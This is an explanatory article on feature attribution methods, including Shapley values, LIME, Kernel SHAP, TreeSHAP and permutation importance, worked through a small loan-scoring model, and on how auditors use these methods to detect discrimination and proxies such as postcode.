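# Feature attribution for tabular and text classifiers, and its use in auditing decisions for discrimination

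## What does it mean to ask a classifier which inputs drove its decision?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a trained statistical model. The model takes in facts about a case, such as the fields of a loan application or the words of a CV, and produces a prediction. A feature attribution method then gives each fact a number for how much it contributed to that prediction. Lenders, employers and public agencies use these numbers to give reasons for their decisions, sometimes because the law requires it, and auditors use them to look for discrimination. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, and Shapley values and LIME are among the best known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the methods' shared output as a list of numbers that divides credit or blame for a single prediction among the inputs.

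### Scores, thresholds and features

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as approve or refuse, fraud or not fraud, and interview or reject. Most classifiers first compute a score, often an estimated probability, and then compare it with a threshold. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, compares the score to the chance of rain and the threshold to the decision about taking an umbrella. The library's default threshold is a probability of 0.5, but the best threshold depends on the purpose. Doctors screening for tumours accept false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, so they want a much lower threshold, and in an insurance example on the same page the best threshold is around 0.02.

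The decision threshold makes it harder to say which inputs "drove" a decision, because an input can change the score a lot without changing the decision, or change it only slightly and still turn a refusal into an approval.

Each input to the model is called a feature. In a table of applicants, each row is an applicant and each column is a feature. Numbers such as income can be used as they are, but categories have to be converted, usually by one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. An applicant who rents gets a 1 under "rents" and a 0 under "owns", so one fact about a person can be spread over several features. Older text classifiers count how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs, which turns a CV into a row with thousands of columns, nearly all of them zero. Language models instead split the text into words and word pieces and convert each one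 into a long list of numbers. Either way, people usually want a score for each word or word piece.

### Readable and unreadable models

Some models hardly need attribution methods because their weights can be read directly. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. In *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, a weight of 0.7 means that raising the feature by one unit roughly doubles the odds of the outcome, provided that all other features stay the same. This holds for every applicant. The size of a weight depends on the feature's units, so income in pounds gets a far smaller weight than income in thousands of pounds. Holding the other features fixed is also a big assumption, since people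 who earn more tend to differ in other ways too.

Boosted trees have no single number that gives a feature's effect. A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no questions that ends in a value. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors that the earlier trees left, and adds up their outputs. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) includes a case study of a payment-fraud model with 87 features and 250 trees, each up to six questions deep, so scoring one transaction can take 1,500 questions. Each question is easy to check by hand, but the same feature may appear in hundreds of places with different cut-offs, and its effect in each place depends on the answers before it.

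Neural networks are even harder to interpret. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and Molnar's *Methods Overview* says humans have "no chance" of tracing the path from input to output. But the number of parts in a model matters less than whether those parts combine features. The same chapter notes that an ensemble of boosted trees is readable if the developer limits each tree to one question, because each tree then uses only one feature and the contributions of different features add up.

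Post hoc methods are applied after training and don't require the model's internals to be readable. Many of them use only the model's inputs and outputs, altering the inputs and recording how the output changes.

### A small loan model

Mixing causes trouble even in a model small enough to print in full. Suppose that a lender records three things about each applicant, as 0 or 1: stable income (I), low debt (D) and a northern postcode (P). The score is

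score = 20 + 30I + 20D + 20ID + 10P

and the lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. The term ID is I multiplied by D, so it adds its 20 points only when the applicant has both stable income and low debt. The formula allows eight kinds of applicant.

| Stable income (I) | Low debt (D) | Northern postcode (P) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | refuse |
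| 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | approve |

The applicant (1,1,0) scores 90, and (0,0,0) scores 20. How much of the 70-point gap is due to income depends on the order in which we change the inputs. If we start from (0,0,0) and change income first, stable income adds 30 points and low debt then adds 40. If we change debt first, low debt adds 20 points and stable income then adds 50. Both accounts sum to 70 and describe the formula correctly. They differ in which input is credited with the 20 points of the ID term, which the formula adds only when an applicant has both stable income and low debt.

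Statisticians call this an interaction. Molnar's *Feature Interaction* gives a similar example in which a big house costs 100,000 more than a small one in a bad location and 200,000 more in a good one, so "the effect of size" has no single value. The formula doesn't determine how to divide the shared part between the inputs, so an attribution method needs its own rule for doing so. Shapley values average over the possible orders, which gives income 40 points and debt 30. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input and can divide the gap differently.

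Which inputs drove a decision depends on the comparison case as much as on the rule. The applicant (1,0,0) scores 50 and the lender refuses him. His debt explains the refusal if we compare him with (1,1,0), but his postcode explains it if we compare him with (1,0,1), whose finances are identical to his. Sarpong and Commey point out that every additive method needs such a reference, whether or not its user states it. Common choices are a row of zeros, the average applicant, or a sample from the training data.

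### One decision, many decisions, and the world outside

"Why did the lender refuse this applicant?" is a local question, about one output. "How much does the model rely on postcode?" is a global question, about the model's behaviour over many cases, and the answer depends on who applies as well as on the formula. A northern postcode is worth 10 points to every applicant, less than either of the other two features, and it changes the decision only for people with stable income and high debt. Postcode therefore determines most decisions if most of the lender's applicants are in that group, but hardly affects who gets a loan if few are.

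Both questions are about the model, but people easily confuse them with questions about the world, such as what makes people default. *Methods Overview* describes a stack of layers in which data capture part of the world, a model captures part of the data, and an explanation captures part of the model. The loan formula awards points for living in the north, but this doesn't mean that moving north makes anyone more likely to repay. A large northern employer may have been hiring in the years that the training data cover, or the lender's old staff may have chased late payments less aggressively there.

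Sarpong and Commey collected three misreadings from published applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and that a feature with a higher attribution matters more to the underlying phenomenon. The loan model contradicts the second. Income gets 40 points under Shapley averaging for the applicant (1,1,0), yet taking away her stable income would cut her score from 90 to 40, a loss of 50. The attribution is a fair share of a total, not a forecast of what any change would do. Their warning about the first misreading may be too strict for a model that an auditor can rerun at will, because changing one input and watching the output is a valid experiment on the model, though not on borrowers.

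The choice between explaining the model and explaining the world also affects how to compute attributions when features are correlated. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that neither way of computing Shapley values is best in general. A different calculation worked better in each of their two cases, credit risk and biological discovery. A borrower wants to know what the lender's formula responds to, even if the formula is odd, whereas a biologist cares about the formula mainly as a guide to the biology. Discrimination audits need to ask about both the model, such as whether it uses race, and the world, such as why postcode and race are correlated.

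### The vocabulary of discrimination

The law restricts disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A lender that required 60 points from men and 70 from women would be engaging in disparate treatment. SHRM's *What are disparate impact and disparate treatment?*, a short guide for human resources staff, describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination. A model has no intentions, so the obvious check is whether its calculation uses the protected characteristic itself.

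Disparate impact arises when a neutral rule burdens one group more than others, regardless of intent. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, adds that the harm must be unjustified, and traces the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because its job criteria disproportionately screened out Black applicants and had no significant relation to job performance. US enforcement of the doctrine has since shrunk. Smith (2025), in *Compliance Roundup*, reported that the federal employment regulator was dropping its disparate-impact investigations although the statute had not changed. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule that removed the doctrine from the main US credit regulation, effective July 21, 2026. The concept is still as useful as before for describing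 what a model does.

A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic because the two are correlated. If most people in the north of the city are white and most in the south are not, then P is a proxy for race, even if nobody at the lender thought about it.

The impact ratio measures unequal outcomes by dividing one group's rate of favourable decisions by that of the most favoured group. Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black applicants all have stable income and high debt, and that 80 of the white applicants but only 40 of the Black applicants live in the north. The loan model approves all the northerners and no one else. The approval rates are therefore 80% and 40%, and the impact ratio is 0.5. The whole gap comes from region, the feature with the fewest points. A ratio of 1 corresponds to statistical parity, which Popoola and Sheppard (2026) define in *Fairness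 of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* as an equal probability of the favourable prediction in every group.

In a swap test, the auditor changes only the protected characteristic, or the words that signal it, and measures how the output changes. For a text classifier, this could mean replacing "Mr" with "Ms" in a covering letter and scoring the letter again. Popoola and Sheppard describe a related but more demanding idea, counterfactual fairness, which requires the prediction to stay the same when the characteristic changes in a "causally consistent way". Anything the characteristic influences, perhaps including where a person lives, would then have to change too, whereas a swap test keeps the postcode the same.

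### Who asks, and what they want

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about fifty people from some thirty organisations. Most of the explanations in use went to engineers who were debugging their own models, and feature attribution was the most common kind. One data scientist wondered whether 5 features might do as well as the 60 in use. None of the interviewees had deployed a global technique. For debugging, a rough attribution is often good enough. If it shows that a fraud model relies on a field that ought to be irrelevant, the engineer can investigate.

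Compliance staff need explanations that will withstand later review, so in the fraud case study they want logs from which they can reconstruct the reasoning behind any blocked payment. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed twenty finance professionals during 2025, most of them in Europe. One, a consultant who certifies AI systems, told them that a system without explainability would not get approval. But colleagues can't always use an attribution once they have it. Another interviewee had shown charts of estimated Shapley values to a business team that was used to regression coefficients, and the team could not follow them. The interviewee ended up sorting the features by hand into "linear", "inverse" and "complex". The team wanted one fixed weight per feature, which a model with many interactions does not have.

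Regulators and outside auditors want evidence and documentation that a system meets legal and ethical standards, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). Much of what they ask concerns the system's overall behavior, since one applicant's attribution reveals little about how a lender treats a group. Journalists ask similar questions, but they can rarely run the model as often as most attribution methods require, so they tend to work from outcomes. In 2016, for example, ProPublica's reporters used Florida court records to compare how often a commercial risk score erred for Black and for white defendants.

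People affected by a decision want to know whether to reapply or contest it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied a scenario in which a bank grants credit when a risk score falls below 0.5 and explains the result to the customer. The study assumed that the bank was truthful but noted that the bank and the customer may have opposing interests. A customer's lawyer needs a different kind of explanation. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) notes that lawyers may be unable to audit a system or interpret the raw audit data.

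In the loan model, income carries the most points, so it would be accurate to tell applicant (0,0,0) that income was the biggest factor. But it would be poor advice, because stable income alone would raise the score only to 50. To get the loan, this applicant needs stable income and either low debt or a northern postcode. A lawyer acting for (1,0,0) would care much more about the neighbour to the north who had the same income and debt and got the loan.

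## How is a single decision divided among the data fields?

The applicant (0,0,0) has unstable income, high debt and a postcode outside the north. She scores 20, and the lender refuses her. The best possible applicant, (1,1,1), scores 100, so one way to explain the refusal is to divide the 80-point gap among the three features. The methods for doing this all assign 10 points to postcode, because a northern postcode adds 10 points to any applicant's score. They can divide the other 70 points differently between income and debt, because the effect of each depends on the other.

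### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest procedure is to change one feature, rerun the model, and restore the feature before changing the next. Stable income alone raises the applicant's score from 20 to 50, low debt alone raises it to 40, and a northern postcode alone raises it to 30. These effects of 30, 20 and 10 points add up to 60, leaving 20 of the 80 points unaccounted for. Those 20 points come from the ID term, which no single change can trigger.

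Removing each field separately from (1,1,1) gives the opposite error. Removing stable income lowers the score by 50 points, removing low debt by 40, and removing the postcode by 10. These drops add up to 100 because this method counts the shared 20 points twice.

Each of these numbers is correct as a measure of what would happen if that feature alone changed. The procedure needs only 22 model calls for a table with 21 features. But it can miss an effect completely. If we record only the lender's decision and not the score, all three effects are zero, because no single change raises the applicant's score to 60. The same thing happens whenever an applicant has two faults and either one would be enough for a refusal.

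### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his solution in 1953 to the game theory problem of how cooperating players should share what they earn together. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied it to model predictions in 2010. Lundberg and Lee named the approach SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and released a software library for it.

When the "game" is a model's prediction, the players are the features. Let v(S) be the score of an invented applicant who has the refused applicant's values for the features in the set S and the reference's values for all the others. If the reference is (1,1,1), then v of the empty set is 100, v({I}) is 50 because (0,1,1) scores 50, and v of all three features is 20. The Shapley value of feature i is

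φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in score when feature i switches to the refused applicant's value. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S switch before i does. The formula is therefore an average over orders, and three features have only six.

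| Order of switching | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, postcode | −50 | −20 | −10 |
| income, postcode, debt | −50 | −20 | −10 |
| debt, income, postcode | −30 | −40 | −10 |
| debt, postcode, income | −30 | −40 | −10 |
| postcode, income, debt | −50 | −20 | −10 |
| postcode, debt, income | −30 | −40 | −10 |
| **Average** | **−40** | **−30** | **−10** |

Every row sums to −80, so the averages do too.

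Shapley argued that a fair division should satisfy four axioms, and proved that taking the average is the only rule that satisfies them all. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) sets out the axioms as follows. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole amount. Symmetry means that two players who always make the same difference get the same share. The dummy axiom means that a player who never makes a difference gets nothing. Linearity means that the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each.

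We can solve the loan model from the axioms alone, without listing any orders. By linearity, we can treat the formula as the sum of four small models, 30I, 20D, 10P and 20ID. In each of the first three, only one feature affects the output, so that feature gets the whole amount. In 20ID, income and debt have identical roles, so symmetry gives them 10 points each. In total, income gets 40 points, debt 30 and postcode 10, all with minus signs for the refused applicant.

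Lundberg and Lee derived the same rule from slightly different properties. One is local accuracy, which is another name for efficiency. Another is consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. They also compared Shapley values with the judgements of people recruited online. In one question, a patient had a sickness score of 5 with either fever or cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. When a patient has both, Shapley averaging gives each symptom 1 point, the mean of +5 when it is added first and −3 when it is added second. People's answers matched Shapley values much better than they matched LIME or a rival method for neural networks. This support is modest because it comes from two toy problems with 30 and 52 respondents.

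A Shapley value can also hide the interaction it divides. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) proposed SHAP interaction values, which show the effects of pairs separately. For the refused applicant, they would be −50 for income, −40 for debt, −10 for postcode and +20 for the pair of income and debt. The pair's value is positive because having both faults takes off 20 fewer points than the two faults would separately.

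The uniqueness proof applies once somebody has chosen v, including the reference and the output to explain. If we explain the decision instead of the score, we look in each order for the switch that turns approval into refusal. That switch is income in four of the six orders, debt in one and postcode in one. Postcode therefore gets the same share as debt, although it has only a third as many points.

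### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME a year before SHAP. When LIME fits its linear model to the altered copies of the applicant, copies that resemble her count for more. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, z is an altered copy, π(z) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weights of g are the explanation.

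*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the sampling works for tables. The software cuts each numerical feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. For every copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then draws a value within that bin. It draws each feature separately, even if the features are highly correlated in the real data, so a copy can combine a very low income with a very large mortgage. According to the LIME library's documentation, the software draws categories, such as type of housing, in proportion to their frequency in the training data. The linear model then receives only a 1 or a 0 for each feature, depending on whether the copy falls into the same bin or category as the applicant.

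Each additional feature that differs multiplies the proximity weight by the same factor, which the user can change by setting a "kernel width".

The penalty in the original paper is a hard limit on the number of features in the explanation. The lasso, a selection procedure, chooses the features, and ordinary least squares then sets their weights. The library instead uses ridge regression by default, which shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg found that this shrinkage makes almost no difference with the default 5,000 copies. The limit on features can matter much more. If we limited the explanation of the loan model to two features, LIME would keep income and debt and drop postcode, the one feature that could be a proxy for race.

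Suppose that a copy's proximity weight falls by a factor of three for every changed feature, and that the copies cover all eight kinds of applicant equally. The refused applicant has weight 1, a copy with one change has 1/3, a copy with two has 1/9, and (1,1,1) has 1/27. Stable income adds 30 points for someone with high debt and 50 for someone with low debt, and the fitted effect is a weighted average of the two. The applicant has high debt, so each low-debt copy has a third of the weight of the matching high-debt copy, and low-debt copies hold a quarter of the total weight. The fitted effect of income is therefore ¾ × 30 + ¼ × 50 = 35. By the same reasoning, debt gets ¾ × 20 + ¼ × 40 = 25, and postcode gets 10. With equal weights, both averages would be half and half, giving 40 for income, 30 for debt and 10 for postcode.

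| A copy's weight, for each feature that differs | Income | Debt | Postcode | Fitted score for (0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls almost to zero | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| falls to a third | 35 | 25 | 10 | 18.75 |
| falls to about 74% (library default for three features) | 38.5 | 28.5 | 10 | 16.4 |
| stays the same | 40 | 30 | 10 | 15 |

These are the effects of switching to 1. The library instead reports the effect of the applicant's own value, so it would print −35 for unstable income.

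With a very narrow kernel, LIME gives the same answer as changing one feature at a time. With equal weights, it matches the Shapley values, but only because no interaction in this model involves more than two features. If the formula also gave a 24-point bonus to applicants with all three advantages, each feature's Shapley value would rise by 8 points, but its equally weighted LIME value would rise by only 6.

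The last column shows that LIME's linear model can be wrong even about the applicant it is meant to explain. When the weights fall by a factor of three, it predicts 18.75 for a score of 20, and its effects sum to 70 instead of 80. Lundberg and Lee treat this as a defect, which it is if the purpose is to divide up the gap. But LIME is meant to describe how the model behaves near the applicant, and an average over nearby cases doesn't have to match the gap to a distant one.

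A more serious problem is that the default definition of "near" is very loose. The library's documentation gives the default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, while Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 inside the root. Under their weight formula, a copy that differs from the applicant in every feature still gets 41% of the full weight with the documented width and 51% with theirs, regardless of the number of features.

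Another problem is that LIME uses only the applicant's bins, so two people whose values fall into the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Suppose one earns £31,000, the other earns £39,000, and the model has a cut-off at £35,000. If both incomes are in the same quarter of the training data, LIME can't show that the cut-off separated them. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that on linear models, LIME's effects are proportional to the true weights and unused features get zero. They found artefacts that can mislead on models that divide the data into regions, such as decision trees. Lenders have little need of LIME for linear models, and boosted trees are among the models they most want to explain.

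### Estimating Shapley values with fewer model calls

The loan model has eight kinds of applicant, so computing exact Shapley values takes eight calls to the model. A table with 21 features has 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million. Users also tend to average over several references (called "background rows" in the software), which multiplies the number of calls. By default, *kernelshap*, a package for the statistical language R, computes exact values for up to 8 features and partly relies on sampling when there are more.

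**Permutation sampling** uses a random selection of orders instead of all of them. *permshap*, a function in the *kernelshap* package, starts with the applicant's values, switches them one by one to the reference's, then switches them back in the same order. If the order is income, debt, postcode, the refused applicant's score rises from 20 to 50, 90 and 100 on the way out, then falls to 50, 30 and 20 on the way back. Income accounts for 30 points on the way out and 50 on the way back, an average of 40. Debt accounts for 40 and 20, an average of 30, and postcode for 10 both times.

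Mayer and Wüthrich proved that a single round trip, in any order, gives the exact Shapley values as long as no interaction involves more than two features. With larger interactions, one trip can be far off. In one of their examples, with a complicated interaction among three features, a single round trip gave one of them 1.48 when its true value was 0.60, although the total for the three was right. Averaging over more trips reduces the error, but only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many calls.

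**Kernel SHAP**, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates all the Shapley values at once with a regression. They noticed that LIME's objective produces exact Shapley values if the user removes the penalty and gives each combination the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n,s) × s × (n − s) ]

where s is the number of features that have the applicant's values and C(n,s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of n. When s is 0 or n, the weight is infinite, which forces the linear model to match both the reference and the applicant exactly. This is how Kernel SHAP avoids the error in the last column of the LIME table. With 21 features, a combination with one feature switched has a weight of 1/21, and a combination with ten switched has a weight of about one two-millionth. Combinations near either end get the most weight because they come closest to showing what a feature does alone or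 what its absence does to an otherwise complete set.

Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of combinations, because using all of them would save nothing. The sample is much more useful if the software scores each invented applicant along with her mirror image, who has the opposite value for every feature. In the loan model, (1,0,0) and its mirror image (0,1,1) both score 50, so income must be worth as much as debt and postcode together. (0,0,1) scores 30 and its mirror image (1,1,0) scores 90, so income and debt together must be worth 60 more than postcode. The three shares must also add up to 80, so they can only be 40 for income, 30 for debt and 10 for postcode. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that a few such pairs are always enough to determine the shares when interactions involve at most two features.

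Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, found the general reason why pairing helps. Shapley values depend only on the differences between mirror images, and pairing removes their averages from the regression, so the averages no longer add noise.

### What the estimates cost in practice

The number of calls matters most when each one is slow or expensive, as with a large language model. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, asked three such models to estimate the chance that a loan would be repaid, given 21 features of the application. They used permutation sampling with four orders and five background rows, which they estimated would take 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls per case. For Kernel SHAP they estimated 5 × 21² = 2,205 calls, five times as many. Explaining 250 cases by permutation sampling therefore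 needed 110,000 calls for each language model. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used the same settings and estimate in a follow-up that added data on bankruptcies and expiring licences.

Both figures are probably too low. According to the SHAP library's documentation, its permutation method goes through each order forwards and backwards, which takes 2 × 22 model calls per order for each background row. With four orders and five rows, that makes 880 calls; the published 440 counts only one direction. The figure for Kernel SHAP comes from a rule of thumb about how computation grows, but users can set the actual number of combinations. In the version from RAPIDS, a collection of software for graphics processors, the default is 2,048 plus twice the number of features. For 21 features this is 2,090 combinations, and running each on five background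 rows would take 10,450 calls.

Permutation sampling still takes less computation at these settings, but mainly because it does much less sampling. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of evaluations, as Mayer and Wüthrich did for an example with ten features. Permutation sampling was more accurate per sample, but each of its samples requires ten times as many evaluations as a pair in Kernel SHAP. After they adjusted for this, Kernel SHAP was more accurate. They still suggest preferring permutation sampling because, unlike Kernel SHAP, it always gives the right total to a group of features that doesn't interact with the rest.

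### The tree algorithm

For boosted trees and other models built from decision trees, the algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues, usually called TreeSHAP, computes Shapley values directly from the trees, without sampling. By linearity, the Shapley values of 250 trees are the sums of the values for each tree, and a tree is in turn a sum over its end points. Each end point depends only on the features in the questions that lead to it. In the payment-fraud model, which has 87 features and trees six questions deep, that means at most six features. Each end point therefore has at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations to consider, instead of 2⁸⁷ for the whole model, and the algorithm avoids listing even those.

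TreeSHAP's results are exact, so running it twice gives the same numbers. It is also much faster than sampling methods, which Lundberg and colleagues estimated would take almost two days of processor time to explain a 333-feature model of kidney disease and more than three years to compute its interaction values.

They also showed a flaw in an older shortcut by Ando Saabas, which follows the applicant's path down each tree and credits every change in the expected output to the feature just tested. This method considers the features in only one order, the order in which the tree tests them. When several conditions must all hold, the features near the top of the tree get much less credit than those near the bottom, although all of them matter equally.

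When a tree branches on a feature that is "missing" from a combination, TreeSHAP by default follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by how many training cases went each way. Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP usually fill in the missing values from the background rows, so Mayer and Wüthrich warn that their results usually differ from TreeSHAP's.

### Estimators in 2025 and 2026

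Kernel SHAP now has several more accurate successors. Leverage SHAP (Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter, 2025) fits the same regression but samples differently. According to *RelShap* (2026), it chooses combinations by their leverage, a measure of how strongly one data point can pull a fitted line, and has a mathematical guarantee of accuracy. RegressionMSR, also from 2025, fits boosted trees to the sampled scores, computes the exact Shapley values of those trees, and then corrects for the trees' errors. OddSHAP, developed by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses boosted trees to find the most important interactions, then fits a regression that contains only the kinds of terms that can affect a Shapley value.

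Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight tasks, with about 100 evaluations per feature. The hardest task used a crime dataset with 101 features.

| Estimator | Mean squared error, crime data | Average rank over eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.13 | 1.50 |

Leverage SHAP had a lower error than permutation sampling on every task, so regression seems to be more accurate for the same number of calls when that number is this large. OddSHAP had the lowest error on all four tasks with 60 or more features, but other methods beat it on the four smaller ones. The benchmark is of little use to an auditor who can run only a few round trips per case. With 21 features, 100 evaluations per feature would be 2,100 combinations for each background row, about twelve times as many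 as in the loan study.

Some new methods estimate something other than the Shapley value. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) saves time by giving extra weight to the smallest and largest combinations when drawing samples, and so estimates a related quantity called a semivalue. On the two datasets where exact methods could run, its explanations scored about as well as theirs or better, but its values may differ from SHAP's even with unlimited sampling.

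The Python library shapiq includes many of the established estimators, such as Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling, along with several newer methods. Sarpong and Commey recommend choosing by model type: TreeSHAP for trees, a low-compute, gradient-based approximation for neural networks, and Kernel SHAP for everything else. A lender that uses boosted trees therefore has little to gain from the newer sampling methods. They are more useful to an outside auditor who can send applications to a model and read the scores but can't inspect the model.

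## How is a whole model's reliance on a field measured?

Several global measures show how much a lender's model relies on a field such as postcode across all applicants. Some measure how much accuracy the model loses without the field's information, one measures whether the lender needed the field at all, and others measure how far the field moves the scores, so a field can rank high on one measure and low on another.

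### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance measures a model's reliance on a field by how much accuracy the model loses when that field's values are shuffled among applicants. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, but it works for any model. It requires a table of past applicants with known outcomes.

1. Run the model on the table and measure its error.
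2. Shuffle one column, so that applicants get each other's values for that field, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered table and measure the error again.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times, because each one is random, and average the increases in error.

Suppose that 800 people apply to the lender, 100 of each of the eight kinds, and that all its decisions are correct. Shuffling the postcodes gives about half of the applicants a different value. Postcode affects the decision only for the 200 people with stable income and high debt, so about 100 decisions become wrong. The error rate rises from 0 to 12.5%, and this rise of 12.5 points is the importance of postcode. Debt affects the decision only for the 200 people with stable income and a postcode outside the north, so its importance is also 12.5 points. Income affects the decision for 600 people, so its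 importance is 37.5 points.

The ranking depends on how we measure error. If we use the squared error of the scores and treat the original scores as correct, income gets 850, debt 500 and postcode 50. Postcode then gets a tenth as much as debt, although the two tie when we count wrong decisions. An auditor who wants to know which fields affect who gets a loan should count wrong decisions.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the model's error after shuffling the field's values by its error before. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the field, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles the error. Ratios are easier to compare across problems with different units, but they are unstable when the original error is small.

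### Refitting without the field

Another approach is to delete the column, train a new model on the remaining ones, and compare the two models' errors. This measures whether the lender needs the field. As Fisher and colleagues point out, the result depends on two models, so it doesn't measure how much either relies on the field. Postcode could get a refitting score near zero even if the original model uses it heavily, because the new model can make up for the loss with other columns. Refitting also takes one training run per field and requires the training data, which an outside auditor rarely has.

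### Averaging Shapley values

The third measure starts from Shapley values for many applicants, drops the signs, and averages them:

importance of field j = (1/n) Σ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

where φⱼ(xᵢ) is the Shapley value of field j for applicant i, and n is the number of applicants. With all 800 applicants as the reference, income gets 20 points, debt 15 and postcode 5. This measure doesn't use outcomes, so it shows how far a field moves the scores, whether or not that makes them more accurate. If a model has picked up a chance pattern in its training data, the field involved can have a large mean absolute SHAP value and no permutation importance on new applicants.

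### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A partial dependence plot shows whether the score rises steadily with income or jumps at a cut-off, which a single number can't show. To draw one, we set everyone's income to the same value, average the scores, and repeat this for other values. If all 800 applicants had stable income, the average score would be 75, and if none did, it would be 35.

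Accumulated local effects, which Apley (2016) introduced in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, use much smaller changes. For age, we divide the applicants into narrow bands. We score everyone in the band from 38 to 42 twice, once with their age set to 38 and once with it set to 42, leaving their other fields unchanged, and average the differences. We do the same for every other band, then add up the averages from the youngest band to the oldest to get the curve. This takes two model calls per person, however many bands there are. Partial dependence takes one call per person for every point on the curve, so it needs 25 times as many calls for a curve with 50 points.

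| Measure | What it shows | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | accuracy this model loses when the field is uninformative | the model and known outcomes |
| Refitting | accuracy the lender would lose by doing without the field | training data and the training procedure |
| Mean absolute SHAP | how far the field typically moves the output | the model and reference cases |
| Partial dependence | how the average output changes with the field | the model and a sample of cases |
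| Accumulated local effects | the same, from small changes to similar people | the model and a sample of cases |

### When two fields carry the same information

Suppose the lender adds a column for having a permanent job, which nearly always matches the column for stable income. If we delete either column and refit, the new model uses the other instead and is almost as accurate. Each field therefore looks dispensable, although deleting both would make the model far less accurate.

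The effect is large even at correlations below 1. In a linear model, a field's refitting score is proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is its correlation with the other field. At a correlation of 0.9, each field keeps 19% of the importance it would have if the two were unrelated. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated example in which two fields with a correlation of 0.9 rank below a field with half their weight.

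Permutation importance doesn't collapse this way, because the model stays the same. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) notes that if a model uses two redundant fields, shuffling one can still make its predictions worse, even when the fields' correlation is close to 1. But the score shrinks if training splits the 30 points for stable income evenly between the two columns. Shuffling either one then adds only a quarter of the squared error that shuffling a single 30-point column would. In *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle the two fields together and then retrain.

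### When effects cancel out

Suppose a model gives self-employed applicants 20 extra points if they are over 40 and subtracts 20 if they are younger. If the self-employed are evenly split between the two age groups, the average effect of self-employment is zero, even though it moves every self-employed person's score by 20 points. A partial dependence plot would also be flat. A ranking by signed averages would therefore put self-employment at the bottom and miss a rule that penalizes younger self-employed applicants.

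Averaging signed Shapley values has a further problem if the reference is the average applicant. The fields' averages must then sum to zero, as Zhu and Apley (2025) explain in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. In the loan model, each field's average is exactly zero.

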